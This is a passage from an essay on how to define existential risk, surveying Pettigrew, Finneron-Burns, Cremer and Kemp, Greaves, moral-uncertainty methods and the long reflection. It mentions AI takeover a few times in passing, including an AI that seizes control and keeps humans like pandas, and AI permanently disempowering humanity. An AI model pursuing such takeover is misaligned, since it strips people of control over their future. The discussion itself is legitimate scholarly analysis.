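Pettigrew argues that even a total utilitarian who expects the future to be good may have reason to prefer extinction. His argument relies on risk aversion, which he illustrates with Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same enjoyment from each new species she sees. She can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has a higher expected value, but it seems reasonable to choose the first.

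The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows this by adjusting the weight of each outcome according to how it ranks among the possibilities. For example, we could find the weight of the best outcome by raising its probability to the power of 1.5. An even chance then has a weight of about 0.35, so Sheila would value the gamble as much as a guarantee of about 35 species. In general, this formula gives bad outcomes more weight and good outcomes less weight than their probabilities alone would.

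Pettigrew applies the theory to four possible futures. The unit of value is one year of an extremely happy human life. The last column shows the weights that follow from his numbers when the power is 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Good but not great | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | About 1.5% |
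| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The long and happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so humanity's prospects have a high expected value. But the weights give the miserable future almost five times as much influence as the happy one. Reducing the risk of extinction makes both futures more likely, and to someone who uses these weights, the added chance of misery matters more than the added chance of happiness. Under Pettigrew's model, it is therefore better to increase the probability of a painless extinction.

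Pettigrew extends the conclusion to people who don't mind risk themselves. In his example, a climber must decide whether her roped group should continue up a dangerous slope. Five of the eight members would take the risk, but three would rather descend, and a fall would badly injure everyone. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He argues that if decisions that could harm others should give extra weight to cautious people, everyone may have to act cautiously about humanity's future.

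Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute that we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all. They also point to the non-identity problem, which arises when our choices determine who will exist. The climber chooses for people already on the rope, but a decision about extinction affects which future people will exist, or whether any will.

The result depends a fair amount on how good the best future would be. Pettigrew allows that art, knowledge and other achievements might add value to a happy future, with no equivalent loss in a miserable one. With the weights in the table, extinction still ranks higher if these goods make the happy future two and a half times as valuable, but not if they make it ten times as valuable. He does not take a position on whether we should accept his conclusion or reject one of its assumptions. In either case,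 two people can agree on how good each outcome would be and how likely it is, but disagree about whether to prevent extinction.

### Harm to existing people

Finneron-Burns condemns most forms of extinction without giving weight to lives that never begin. She relies on contractualism, which says roughly that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. The objection must come from a person's own point of view, and on her account people who never exist don't have one.

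She considers four possible reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people to suffer or die, and traumatise them. She accepts only the last two. Extinction caused by a virus would be wrong because of what happened to the victims. If everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result, neither reason would apply.

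Critics reply that contractualism doesn't by itself exclude possible people, who might have a claim to come into existence. If they do, Finneron-Burns's theory could also imply that the childless world is morally wrong. But it is hard to say who would be wronged in that world, since the people with the supposed claims never exist.

Finneron-Burns and a total utilitarian can both support a treaty against engineered viruses, but they would disagree about Parfit's comparison between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Finneron-Burns objects to the second war mainly on behalf of its victims, most of whom would also die in the first, rather than because of the lost future.

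### How much priority extinction deserves

Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that we might be confident that survival is good and still need to know how good it is before deciding how much to spend on it. Bostrom likewise says that moral theories may differ substantially on how bad existential catastrophe would be and how much priority preventing it should have.

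Some theories give overwhelming priority to reducing existential risk. Pummer suggests that it might be the most important thing in the world even if each possible future person counted for only 0.001% as much as someone alive today. If 10^16 future lives were at stake, they would still count for as much as 100 billion present lives, more than twelve times the current population. But this calculation works only if total value keeps growing as lives are added. Someone who thinks that total value has an upper limit could reject it without giving any individual less weight.

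People who care only about those now alive may reach very different conclusions from the same values. A 1% chance of extinction during their lifetimes would mean 80 million deaths on average. Leech suggests that a risk of about this size may require them to act. A commenter objected that, according to one model, reducing existential risk costs about $100,000 per present life saved, compared with $3,500 for donations to the Against Malaria Foundation. Another commenter cited estimates of $3 to $1,000 per life for work on risks from AI. The first estimate favours malaria prevention and the second favours work on AI, though neither depends on the value of future generations.

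Contractualists may not be able to add up deaths in this way. Many compare individual complaints one at a time, and a person who would die in a pandemic has no stronger complaint than a child who would die of malaria. They could use the number of victims to break ties, but they would still have no reason to give extinction the huge priority that utilitarians give it because of future lives.

Religious views can also condemn extinction without giving its prevention high priority. A Christian commenter on Leech's post argued that concern about existential risk should be somewhat weaker for believers, because God may act in addition to human beings.

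When readers objected that the needs of living people should come first, Pummer replied that he was defending only the claim that reducing existential risk is very important, and had left open how important it is compared with other causes. His argument could therefore justify some work on prevention without settling how much money to move from hospitals to asteroid detection.

### Which other outcomes are as bad

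Different reasons for preventing extinction lead to different conclusions about other outcomes. The table applies Ord's five foundations to three such outcomes. The conclusions are illustrative and not Ord's own.

| Foundation | Everyone freely stops having children | Permanent dictatorship | Comfortable stagnation on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present | Acceptable if the last generation lives well | Bad if people now alive suffer under it | Probably acceptable |
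| The future | Bad if later lives would have been good | Bad unless its subjects live well | Depends on the axiology |
| The past | Bad, because the inheritance ends | Bad if it destroys the inheritance | Possibly acceptable |
| Character | Depends on people's motives | Bad if it makes vices permanent | Possibly a sign of restraint |
| Cosmic significance | Bad if we are alone in the universe | Not clearly bad, since intelligent life continues | Not clearly bad |

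Leech's argument about means is also inconclusive about dictatorship. A dictatorship would frustrate people who value freedom or democracy, but it could serve those who value order, stability or obedience. People who survive in a comfortable, stagnant world may also be unable to pursue some of their ends. A person who wants humanity to explore the galaxy would lose almost everything, while one who wants close families and good music might lose nothing. The total view and the bounded view disagreed similarly about guaranteed stagnation. These disagreements are one reason to prefer a definition that covers only extinction.

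Even people who agree that a bad future isn't worth preserving may disagree about which futures are bad. Clifton, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction*, presents a problem for utilitarians. Extinction seems terrible if we would otherwise have reached a utopia, but not if we would have ended up in a dystopia. Yet a large enough dystopia could contain more total happiness than a small utopia, so a utilitarian might think losing the dystopia is worse. People who care about freedom or justice would probably disagree.

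Different moral views condemn some of the same futures. Bostrom describes a small population living miserably in a ruined ecosystem, with great technological capabilities that nobody uses. He expects general agreement that this would be an existential catastrophe if it were irreversible. Utilitarians would regret the misery and the lost opportunities, and people who feel a duty to their ancestors would regret the ruined inheritance. Someone with a strongly suffering-focused view could also call this future bad, but might prefer it to a flourishing galactic civilisation in which one life in a million was miserable. The galactic civilisation could contain far more suffering in total.

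## Definitions that do without an agreed goal

People with different moral views agree more about extinction than about which other futures would be as bad. A definition that covers permanent dictatorship or stagnation therefore seems to depend on a disputed moral view, and Cremer and Kemp argue that the leading definitions do so without making it clear. Their paper, first published in 2021 and revised in 2024, proposes a way to study existential risk without an agreed standard of value. Other writers have tried to replace evaluative words with descriptions, or to combine rival moral views according to how plausible each seems.

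### The charge of hidden values

Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Strong longtermism holds, roughly, that in some situations we ought to choose whatever we expect to have the best effects on the long-run future. Together, these views suggest that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value and that failing to reach it would be a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp call the approach an ideal type, a simplified model that individual writers fit to different degrees.

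To show how influential the approach is, they point out that Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them in May 2021. A 2018 paper, one of the few to propose a different framework, had 24. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, and Bostrom's papers were also published earlier.

Cremer and Kemp cite two surveys to show that this view is unrepresentative. In one, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, and total utilitarians are a small part of that group. The other, from 2007, covered 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, of whom 90% were men. It describes people who call themselves transhumanists, and Cremer and Kemp say nobody knows how many others would accept transhumanist ideas. They also accept that an unpopular view may be true.

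Cremer and Kemp's best evidence is that Bostrom's classification counts both extinction in a nuclear war next year and a billion years of sustainable, fair life without major technological progress as existential catastrophes. They expect many people to deny that the two are equally bad. Bostrom could reply that outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad, but he also describes stagnation and extinction as "of comparable seriousness", so the objection applies to more than his choice of labels.

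Cremer and Kemp think the more neutral wording of later definitions can make matters worse, because readers can notice and reject Bostrom's explicit transhumanism more easily than the assumptions behind the word "potential". Their main example is Ord's *The Precipice*. Its last chapter discusses settling space admiringly, and the book counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. They say Ord does not explain why farming, cities or states would make humanity more likely to fulfil its potential. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not think they do.

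Cremer and Kemp also see hidden values in Ord's advice about artificial intelligence (AI), which he considers the largest source of existential risk this century. He recommends research into making advanced AI safe, rather than delaying or stopping its development. In a footnote to the 2021 version, they say that researchers in the field are often more willing to stop dangerous biological experiments than AI development, and suggest that this is because AI is central to the techno-utopian vision. This is weaker evidence because, as the footnote acknowledges, researchers may think that a ban on biological experiments is more feasible. Someone who thought nobody could stop AI development might also give the same advice as Ord, whatever future she hoped for.

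### Replies from other moral views

Bostrom and Ord can reply that their concern doesn't depend on total utilitarianism, since both also appeal to duties to ancestors and other non-utilitarian reasons. Cremer and Kemp answer that such reasons explain why people with many different moral views should care about extinction, but not why they should support strong longtermism. Cremer and Kemp consider the non-utilitarian case for longtermism weak so far.

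*Beyond Existential Risk* argues the opposite, that a wide variety of moral views entail strong longtermism and that people don't need to be utilitarians to accept it. Even if this is right, it doesn't fully answer the charge, because two longtermists can agree that the distant future matters most but disagree about what would make it good. For example, a longtermist with a bounded view could welcome the agreement that guarantees stagnation, which one with the total view could call a catastrophe.

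A better reply is that some researchers state their moral assumptions openly. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead says that the importance of preventing extinction depends heavily on ethical questions, including whether it matters that people exist in the future at all. The field has also become more varied. Beard and Torres distinguish its original transhumanist school from a later longtermist one, and from a third that grew out of contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. The charge therefore applies better to the most famous definitions than to everyone who studies existential risk.

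### Separating extinction from ethics

Cremer and Kemp would divide the subject into four fields:

- Extinction ethics: how good or bad human extinction would be.
- Existential ethics: how good or bad different forms of society would be.
- Catastrophic risks: what makes global catastrophes more or less likely.
- Extinction risks: what makes human extinction more or less likely, including other catastrophes.

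If a definition of existential risk doesn't presuppose a shared goal, an epidemiologist could estimate the chance that a virus kills everyone without judging the value of future generations, and a philosopher could ask whether a stagnant world would be a tragedy without estimating how likely stagnation is.

The two versions of the paper describe existential ethics slightly differently. In 2021, Cremer and Kemp said it would compare possible futures under different ethical assumptions and so provide grounds for defining existential risk. The revised version puts more emphasis on how societies should be organised now, and refers to what the field "currently calls" an existential risk. Both versions suggest that researchers begin with dystopias that most theories of value would reject, before looking for a shared idea of humanity's potential, but the revised version moves this suggestion from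 a footnote into the main text.

One benefit of the division is clarity. Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, and Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds similar confusion among researchers. For example, it says the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. The paper proposes that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of extinction.

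In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, a commenter suggested that a focus on preventing extinction would attract a broader coalition than a focus on improving the long-term future in other ways. The commenter saw a drawback in that fewer people would then be working on society's values.

The main drawback of defining existential risk as extinction is that it excludes permanent dictatorship. Greaves gives another example, in which extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support but doesn't make humanity die out any sooner. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines an AI that takes control from humanity and creates a nearly worthless future, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as we have conserved giant pandas. None of these outcomes is an extinction, although a great many people would want to prevent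 them.

Cremer and Kemp would still have researchers discuss dictatorship, but under existential ethics. Governments, however, sometimes have to weigh it directly against extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* supposes that terrorists could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian control would make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If the future is worth 100 when humanity survives without that government, creating it lowers expected value from 99 to 95. Someone who considered only extinction would favour creating it even if it made the future 60% less valuable.

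Cremer and Kemp accept that the field needs some debate about existential ethics to ensure that its remedies aren't worse than the risks. For example, they criticise Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", an argument that dangerous technologies may call for extreme surveillance and policing, because an authoritarian state could take over such a system. Their division between ethics and risk lets scientists estimate risks without judging the ethics, but anyone deciding what to do about those risks has to consider both.

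The forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* suggests that an extinction-only definition leaves out less than it seems to. Many dystopias and collapses would keep humanity on Earth, where it would die out much sooner than if it had settled other planets. Most of their harm could therefore count as premature extinction. But this works only if humanity would otherwise have built a vast civilisation in space and if the additional generations had great value, which people with a bounded view may deny. The post also concedes that the argument doesn't cover a totalitarian government that rules the universe until its end.

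### Purely descriptive definitions

Another approach is to keep the dictatorship in the definition but describe it without evaluative words. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both saw possible advantages in this. A descriptive term might make existential risk easier to discuss in scientific settings that discourage explicit value judgements. People who disagree about values might also find such a term easier to share.

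Greaves doubts that either consideration favours a descriptive definition. Scientists can analyse a specific scenario, such as an AI system that makes a regime permanent, in ordinary technical terms without calling it an existential catastrophe. A separate ethical discussion can explain why the scenario deserves attention.

Greaves points out that a descriptive definition does not remove disagreement about values either. If we define an existential catastrophe as extinction or a permanent end to technological progress, people who hold the total view and people who hold the bounded view will agree that guaranteed stagnation qualifies but disagree about whether it is terrible or welcome.

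People need values even to choose a definition of existential risk that contains no evaluative concepts. Greaves notes that the only existing definitions of this kind are based on premature extinction, and even these depend on whose extinction matters. Her own version refers to "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". "Earth-originating" includes our descendants on other planets, because she thinks physical location has no moral importance in itself, and excludes aliens whose survival has nothing to do with ours. Cremer and Kemp would rather study *Homo sapiens*, partly because researchers can ask existing humans what future they want.

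If unconscious machines replaced us, humanity would be extinct under Greaves's definition and Cremer and Kemp's, but not under Bostrom's, which requires only intelligence. Bostrom would class this future as a flawed realisation. If happy, conscious machines replaced us, humanity would be extinct only under Cremer and Kemp's definition. An observer could apply any of the three without making a value judgement, but writing them required deciding whether consciousness or species membership was important enough to include.

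*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) shows how hard it is to extend a descriptive definition beyond extinction. It adds irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. After an irreversible collapse, survivors can never restore the capacities they need for a viable human future. Under permanent disempowerment, people lose all meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and any realistic way to regain it, though they may remain numerous and prosperous.

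Words such as "viable" and "meaningful" bring value judgements back. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human influence as a number between 0 and 1, but they set no threshold and leave open how influence is distributed among people. In the dictatorship, one human has plenty of influence over the future, so whether humanity has lost its influence depends on how many people must share it. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that classifying disempowerment as existential involves judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

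Because Sienicki and Sienicki insist on permanence, a low estimated chance of recovery is not enough to meet their definition. If a dictatorship has a 1% chance of falling, Greaves's test can classify it as soon as it takes over. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, the same takeover would qualify only if the regime really was permanent, which its subjects might not know for centuries.

### Naming the standard each time

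Writers can keep values in the definition and state which ones they are using. The forum post on longtermist terminology recommends stating the relevant theory of population ethics when discussing catastrophic suffering, because on some views a universe full of happy people who occasionally felt sad about their ancestors would be a catastrophe. Its author favours theories that add up well-being, but still objects to terms that assume them. The author complains that, on the usual definitions, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if everyone simply came to accept a different theory.

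Applied to Greaves's test, the recommendation would produce sentences such as "Guaranteed stagnation is an existential catastrophe on the total view, at a threshold of 50%." Someone with the bounded view can accept this sentence and add that stagnation is not a catastrophe on her own view, so she and someone with the total view no longer contradict each other. A writer would also need to state the probabilities, because a total utilitarian who thought expansion very unlikely would classify the event differently.

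This answers the charge of hidden values better than a descriptive definition does, and it still covers dictatorship. It works less well in a law or treaty. A treaty that bans existential catastrophes "on the total view" adopts that view, so governments that reject it have little reason to sign.

The label also becomes uninformative if any view is enough to justify it, because almost every event is a catastrophe by somebody's standard. Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers distinguish risks that look threatening under a broad range of values from those that look threatening only under a particular idea of humanity's potential. A report on a proposed world government, for example, could list the views on which such a government would be a catastrophe and those on which it would not. Readers unsure which view was right would still need to decide what to do.

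### Weighting moral views by credence

A credence is a degree of confidence, expressed as a probability. Someone might have 10% credence in the total view and 90% in the bounded view. If she could combine the two views into one value function, she could use it in Greaves's test without deciding which is right.

If she followed the view she finds most plausible, her decision would depend on how finely she distinguished between theories, a problem Newberry and Ord (2021) explain in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. There are many bounded views with different ceilings. If she divided her 90% equally among ten of them, each would have 9%, and the total view, with 10%, would become her favourite.

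The most widely defended alternative applies expected value to moral views themselves. A person multiplies the value that each view gives an outcome by her credence in that view, then adds the results.

In the earlier three-future example, the probabilities were 0.5 for expansion into space, 0.3 for stagnation and 0.2 for early extinction, and the event to classify makes stagnation certain. The table combines the two views' values in two ways. "Original values" uses the numbers as they stand. "Rescaled values" first divides each view's numbers by that view's value for expansion, so that both sets of values run from 0 to 1.

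| | Total view | Bounded view | Combined, original values | Combined, rescaled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of expansion | 1,000 | 10 | 109 | 1 |
| Value of stagnation | 10 | 9 | 9.1 | 0.811 |
| Value of early extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value before the event | 503 | 7.7 | 57.2 | 0.743 |
| Expected value after the event | 10 | 9 | 9.1 | 0.811 |
| Expected value destroyed | 493 | −1.3 | 48.1 | −0.068 |

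With the original values, the event destroys 48.1 of 57.2 units, or 84%, so it counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. With the rescaled values, it increases expected value by about 9%. The person's credences, the probabilities and each view's own judgements are the same in both calculations.

### Why the units decide the result

If we multiply all the bounded view's values by 100, expansion is worth 1,000 and stagnation 900, but its judgements stay the same, including those about gambles. Greaves's test also gives the same result, because both sides of the inequality increase by the same factor.

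Multiplying one view's values by 100 makes a difference when we add them to another's. With the original numbers, the gap between expansion and extinction is 1,000 on the total view and 10 on the bounded view. Adding those numbers directly assumes that the choice between the two futures matters 100 times as much on the total view as on the bounded view, whereas multiplying the bounded view's values by 100 first assumes that it matters equally on both.

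If s is this ratio and the person has 10% credence in the total view, certain stagnation is an improvement when s is below about 2.4, a loss but not a catastrophe at the 50% threshold when s is between about 2.4 and 19, and a catastrophe when s is above about 19. Changing s has much the same effect as changing the credences. If s is 1, stagnation counts as a catastrophe only when the person has more than 68% credence in the total view. If s is 100, about 2% is enough.

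One way to choose s is to find something that has the same value on both views. This might be the first few happy people in an otherwise empty universe, where the ceiling hardly matters. With the tanh curve used earlier, this gives a ratio of about 147, so stagnation is a catastrophe. But a defender of the bounded view could say that the best possible future should have the same value on both views, which makes s equal to 1. The choice between these methods is partly a moral one, since matching the views at small populations favours the total view, on which value keeps rising long after it has levelled off on the bounded view.

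Newberry and Ord report that there is no widely accepted way to compare values across moral theories, and that philosophers dispute whether such comparisons are possible even in principle. Without them, credence weighting gives no result. It also has trouble with futures that can't be ranked, because on one interpretation, even a tiny credence in a theory that makes most options incomparable makes them incomparable overall.

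If we put every view on the same scale, a future that almost certainly won't happen can change how we classify an unrelated event. Suppose we add a hellish future that both views value at −1,000 but that is too unlikely to affect expected value. The total view's values now cover a range of 2,000, and the bounded view's a range of 1,010. If we rescale both ranges to 1, certain stagnation goes from a small gain to a 73% loss.

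Newberry and Ord mention research that favours equalising the variance instead of the range. The variance measures how widely a view's values are spread. If we calculate it by weighting the three original futures equally, stagnation is again a small gain. But the variance also depends on which outcomes we include, so this method has the same problem.

Keeping the original numbers leads to what Newberry and Ord call fanaticism, in which a theory dominates because the stakes would be enormous if it were true, even if it seems very unlikely to be true. If the total view valued expansion at 10^17 instead of 1,000, with everything else unchanged, a credence of about one in five quadrillion would make guaranteed stagnation a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp likewise observe that these methods tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh its rivals once the future population is large. Credence weighting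 then gives much the same answers as the approach they wanted to avoid.

### The moral parliament

A different approach gives each moral view a share of influence instead of adding up values. Bostrom (2009) described it as "a kind of metaphor" that seemed roughly right. We imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote on what we should do. In the three-future example, the total view would have 10 delegates out of 100 and the bounded view 90. The total view gets no extra delegates for implying that the stakes are higher.

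Under ordinary majority voting, the 90 delegates could ignore the other ten. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This method, which they call proportional chances voting, encourages compromise because even a small party has some chance of getting its way. To avoid actually choosing an option with very little support, they stipulate that the option with the most votes wins, although the delegates don't know this.

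Suppose the parliament is considering the agreement that would make stagnation certain. Without a deal, the agreement has a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of leaving things as they are. Someone then proposes banning the most dangerous research but keeping space travel legal. This would change the probabilities to 40% for expansion, 55% for stagnation and 5% for early extinction.

| | Expected value on the total view | Expected value on the bounded view |
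|---|---|---|
| Things stay as they are | 503 | 7.7 |
| Stagnation becomes certain | 10 | 9 |
| Lottery between these two options | 59.3 | 8.87 |
| Compromise | 405.5 | 8.95 |

Both parties prefer the compromise to the lottery, so they have a reason to vote for it. Under majority voting, the 90 delegates would have rejected the compromise because they could have guaranteed stagnation, which they value at 9. Neither party needed to know how to compare units of value between the two views.

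The result depends on what happens if negotiations fail. If things stayed as they were until everyone agreed, the ten delegates would reject the compromise, because they value the existing situation at 503. The parliament is also of little use if there are only two options and nothing to trade, because the 90 delegates then get their way, however much the other party thinks is at stake.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a moral parliament can produce the same kind of cycle as majority voting. A series of separate decisions can then leave every theory worse off than a different series would have. The parliament could avoid this by making all its decisions at once, but nobody could work out the result of such a complicated negotiation.

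They also accept that they have not fully specified how the parliament works, since real parliaments use many different rules. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, see the same problem and use formal bargaining theory to make the idea precise.

The parliament has a more basic limitation for definitions of existential risk, because it is a method for choosing between actions and doesn't determine what fraction of the future's value an event would destroy. We could use it to justify a ban on dangerous research without settling whether certain stagnation would be an existential catastrophe. If we applied that label to any event that the parliament gives very high priority to preventing, the label would depend on the available policies and their downsides, so an unpreventable disaster might not qualify.

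### Whose credences count

Credence weighting and the moral parliament both start with one person's credences, but a government acts for millions of people whose credences differ. With the original values in the table, someone with 1% credence in the total view would not call certain stagnation a catastrophe, but someone with 3% would. To settle this, they would have to agree on how plausible each moral view is, which may be no easier than agreeing on the views themselves.

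Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, connect this problem to the debate about how governments can justify laws to people who disagree. They contrast taking several moral positions into account with seeking the correct moral theory and applying it to politics. A government could average its citizens' credences, but the average would leave out future people. It would also change as opinions changed, so a successful advertising campaign could make an event count as an existential catastrophe.

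Cremer and Kemp would give citizens a more direct role, using surveys and public deliberation to learn which risks people are willing to take and which futures they want to avoid. A citizens' assembly could discuss the compromise on dangerous research without first assigning a probability to total utilitarianism. Like the imaginary parliament, it might agree on a policy even if its members still disagreed about what goal humanity should pursue.

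## Leaving the goal to later reflection

People who can't agree on a goal may still agree to choose one later. Bostrom and Ord both recommend this for humanity. We don't know which future is best, but our descendants might find out, so we should make sure they exist and can act on what they learn. On this proposal, a definition of existential catastrophe can refer to what people would choose after enough reflection, instead of a goal they share today. An event counts as a catastrophe if it stops people from making that choice or carrying it out.

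### Keeping options open

Bostrom starts from the possibility that our understanding of value is confused and that we cannot yet imagine the best outcomes. He gives the example of an event that would reduce biodiversity and have no other significant effect. Someone unsure whether biodiversity matters for its own sake, but sure that losing it would do no good, has a reason to prevent the event before settling the question.

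Option value is the benefit of being able to choose later, with better information. Suppose humanity must eventually make an irreversible choice between settling the galaxy and staying on Earth, and two standards of value are equally likely to be correct. On the first, settling the galaxy is worth 100 and staying on Earth is worth 10. On the second, the values are reversed. Either choice, if made today, has an expected value of 55. If people wait, and reflection has a 90% chance of leading them to the right choice, the expected value is 91. The option to wait is worth 36, and waiting is better even if it adds a 35% risk of extinction.

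If reflection has only a 60% chance of leading to the right choice, the option is worth 9, which is too little to justify an added extinction risk of 15%. If reflection is no better than tossing a coin, waiting gains nothing. The argument for keeping options open therefore depends on how well reflection works and whether people act on its results.

Bostrom thinks that, besides time, humanity needs better judgement, better global coordination, more technology and resources, and values that haven't become corrupted. The order in which these develop matters, because a civilisation that discovers an easy means of mass destruction before it learns to coordinate may not survive.

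He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket was stable on the launch pad and would be stable in space, but if it hovers, it will run out of fuel and crash. It should burn fuel faster until it escapes Earth's gravity. By analogy, humanity should aim for technological maturity rather than try to preserve its present condition. An anarcho-primitivist could accept that hovering is dangerous but prefer to land, so even this advice about keeping options open favours some futures over others.

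### Ord's long reflection and Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

In *The Precipice*, Ord divides humanity's task into three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, which Cremer and Kemp describe as a patient, collective discussion of what humanity's potential is. It sets out to achieve this potential only after the long reflection.

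On the total view, even a very long delay might do little harm compared with a mistake. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" because a civilisation would need billions of years to reach most of the resources available to it. The delay is worse on a view that gives special weight to people now alive, because they would die before the reflection ended if it postponed technologies that could greatly extend their lives.

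In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, for what goal to give an extremely powerful AI. He didn't think its programmers should impose their own values on everyone else. Instead, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed, and it would need less agreement to rule something out than to bring it about.

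Ord expects real people to reflect, while Yudkowsky wanted a machine to predict what they would conclude. Both describe a shared goal reached through reflection without saying what it is, and both proposals depend on people's considered wishes agreeing to some extent. If the three groups in the voting example kept their rankings after learning everything relevant, Yudkowsky's AI would find that they agree on avoiding extinction but not on which of the other three futures to pursue.

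### The circularity objection

Cremer and Kemp object that Ord's stages can't come in that order. To know whether humanity has reached existential security, we have to know which threats to its potential remain, and that depends on what its potential is. But Ord leaves this question to the long reflection, which begins only once humanity is secure.

Cremer and Kemp also deny that we can reduce the risks without choosing between conflicting values. For example, slowing technological progress endangers the future that a transhumanist hopes for, while other people see more danger in speeding it up. They point out that even the COVID-19 pandemic, a much smaller crisis, produced clashes over what a good society is. When Ord writes that in a place of safety "we will have time to think", they ask who "we" are.

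Keeping one option open can close another. Suppose governments ban self-copying spacecraft until the long reflection is over, so that people can still choose between a settled galaxy and an empty one. The ban requires an authority that can stop every launch, perhaps for centuries, and until it ends nobody can live in a world without such an authority. That loss might be permanent. Bostrom warns that coordination strong enough to monitor the whole population would bring a serious risk of a repressive regime.

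We can't avoid the problem by counting options, either. Every irreversible event rules out countless possible futures, whether it kills the last beetle of some species or the last human. To explain why the last human's death is worse, we have to say which of the lost futures mattered. Cremer and Kemp similarly say that option value presumably includes only morally valuable options, since nobody wants to preserve the option of a dystopia.

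A defender of Ord can reply that we don't need to know the goal to recognise some losses. The heirs to a locked safe know they shouldn't let it burn, even if they don't know what is inside. Cremer and Kemp accept part of this reply. They say almost nobody would want to live in a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike could rule out many plausibly good futures. Beyond extinction, though, they expect much more disagreement about which futures are worth protecting.

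The reply works best for extinction. Even someone who suspects that humanity should die out has a reason to wait, because extinction can't be undone and survivors could still choose it later. Bostrom suggests that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end itself, in case it one day concludes, after long and careful deliberation, that it should. The case for waiting won't persuade a pessimist who is already certain that humanity should die out, or who expects that survivors would refuse to do so however good the arguments were.

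A permanent dictatorship that suppresses free inquiry also passes the test fairly well. We don't have to decide how good its subjects' lives are to recognise that they can't discover and correct the regime's mistakes, so the drugged and cheerful population causes less difficulty here than it did for other definitions. But this reasoning assumes that the regime has probably made serious mistakes, which its supporters may dispute.

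Guaranteed stagnation is harder to classify. It leaves people free to reflect forever but prevents them from acting on one possible conclusion, that they should settle other worlds. Someone with some credence in the total view may regret losing that option, but someone certain of the bounded view has little reason to. Option value appeals to people who are unsure of their values, and many of those who disagree about stagnation may be sure of theirs. A society trying to reach existential security would therefore have to take a position on stagnation before its long reflection began.

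### What convergence would require

Even a long and peaceful period of reflection might not lead people to the same goal. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how likely agreement is and what could replace it. They assume the correct moral view is fussy, so people are unlikely to reach a mostly-great future unless some of them deliberately aim for one.

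They first consider "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". Convergence is widespread if it includes most people with power, accurate if these people come to understand correctly what makes the future good, and motivational if they want to promote the good, whatever it turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor may lack this motive. If she learned that something else would do more good but didn't change her plans at all, her motive would be to help the poor, not to promote the good as such.

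Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts expected convergence of this kind. These readers thought that even a global dictator might well work out what was best, come to want it and mostly achieve it. If they are right, the dictatorship might not be a catastrophe, as long as the dictator keeps an open mind.

### Why present agreement is weak evidence

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but perhaps only as means to other ends. A hedonist, who values only pleasant experience, and someone who values only satisfying preferences can both support a hospital. With much more advanced technology, the hedonist might want to create beings in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, and the other might think such lives nearly worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect more disagreements of this kind once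 people have the power to pursue very specific goals.

People also have reasons to conform. Those with unusual moral views can lose friends and trading partners, and groups can force their views on one another. For example, the Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy, but the US government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Agreement produced by such pressure could disappear if the pressure ended.

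The third reason for doubt is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who start from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whatever directions they take, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* models each person's reflection as an independent random walk on a plane. The expected distance between two people then grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would put them, on average, ten times as far apart.

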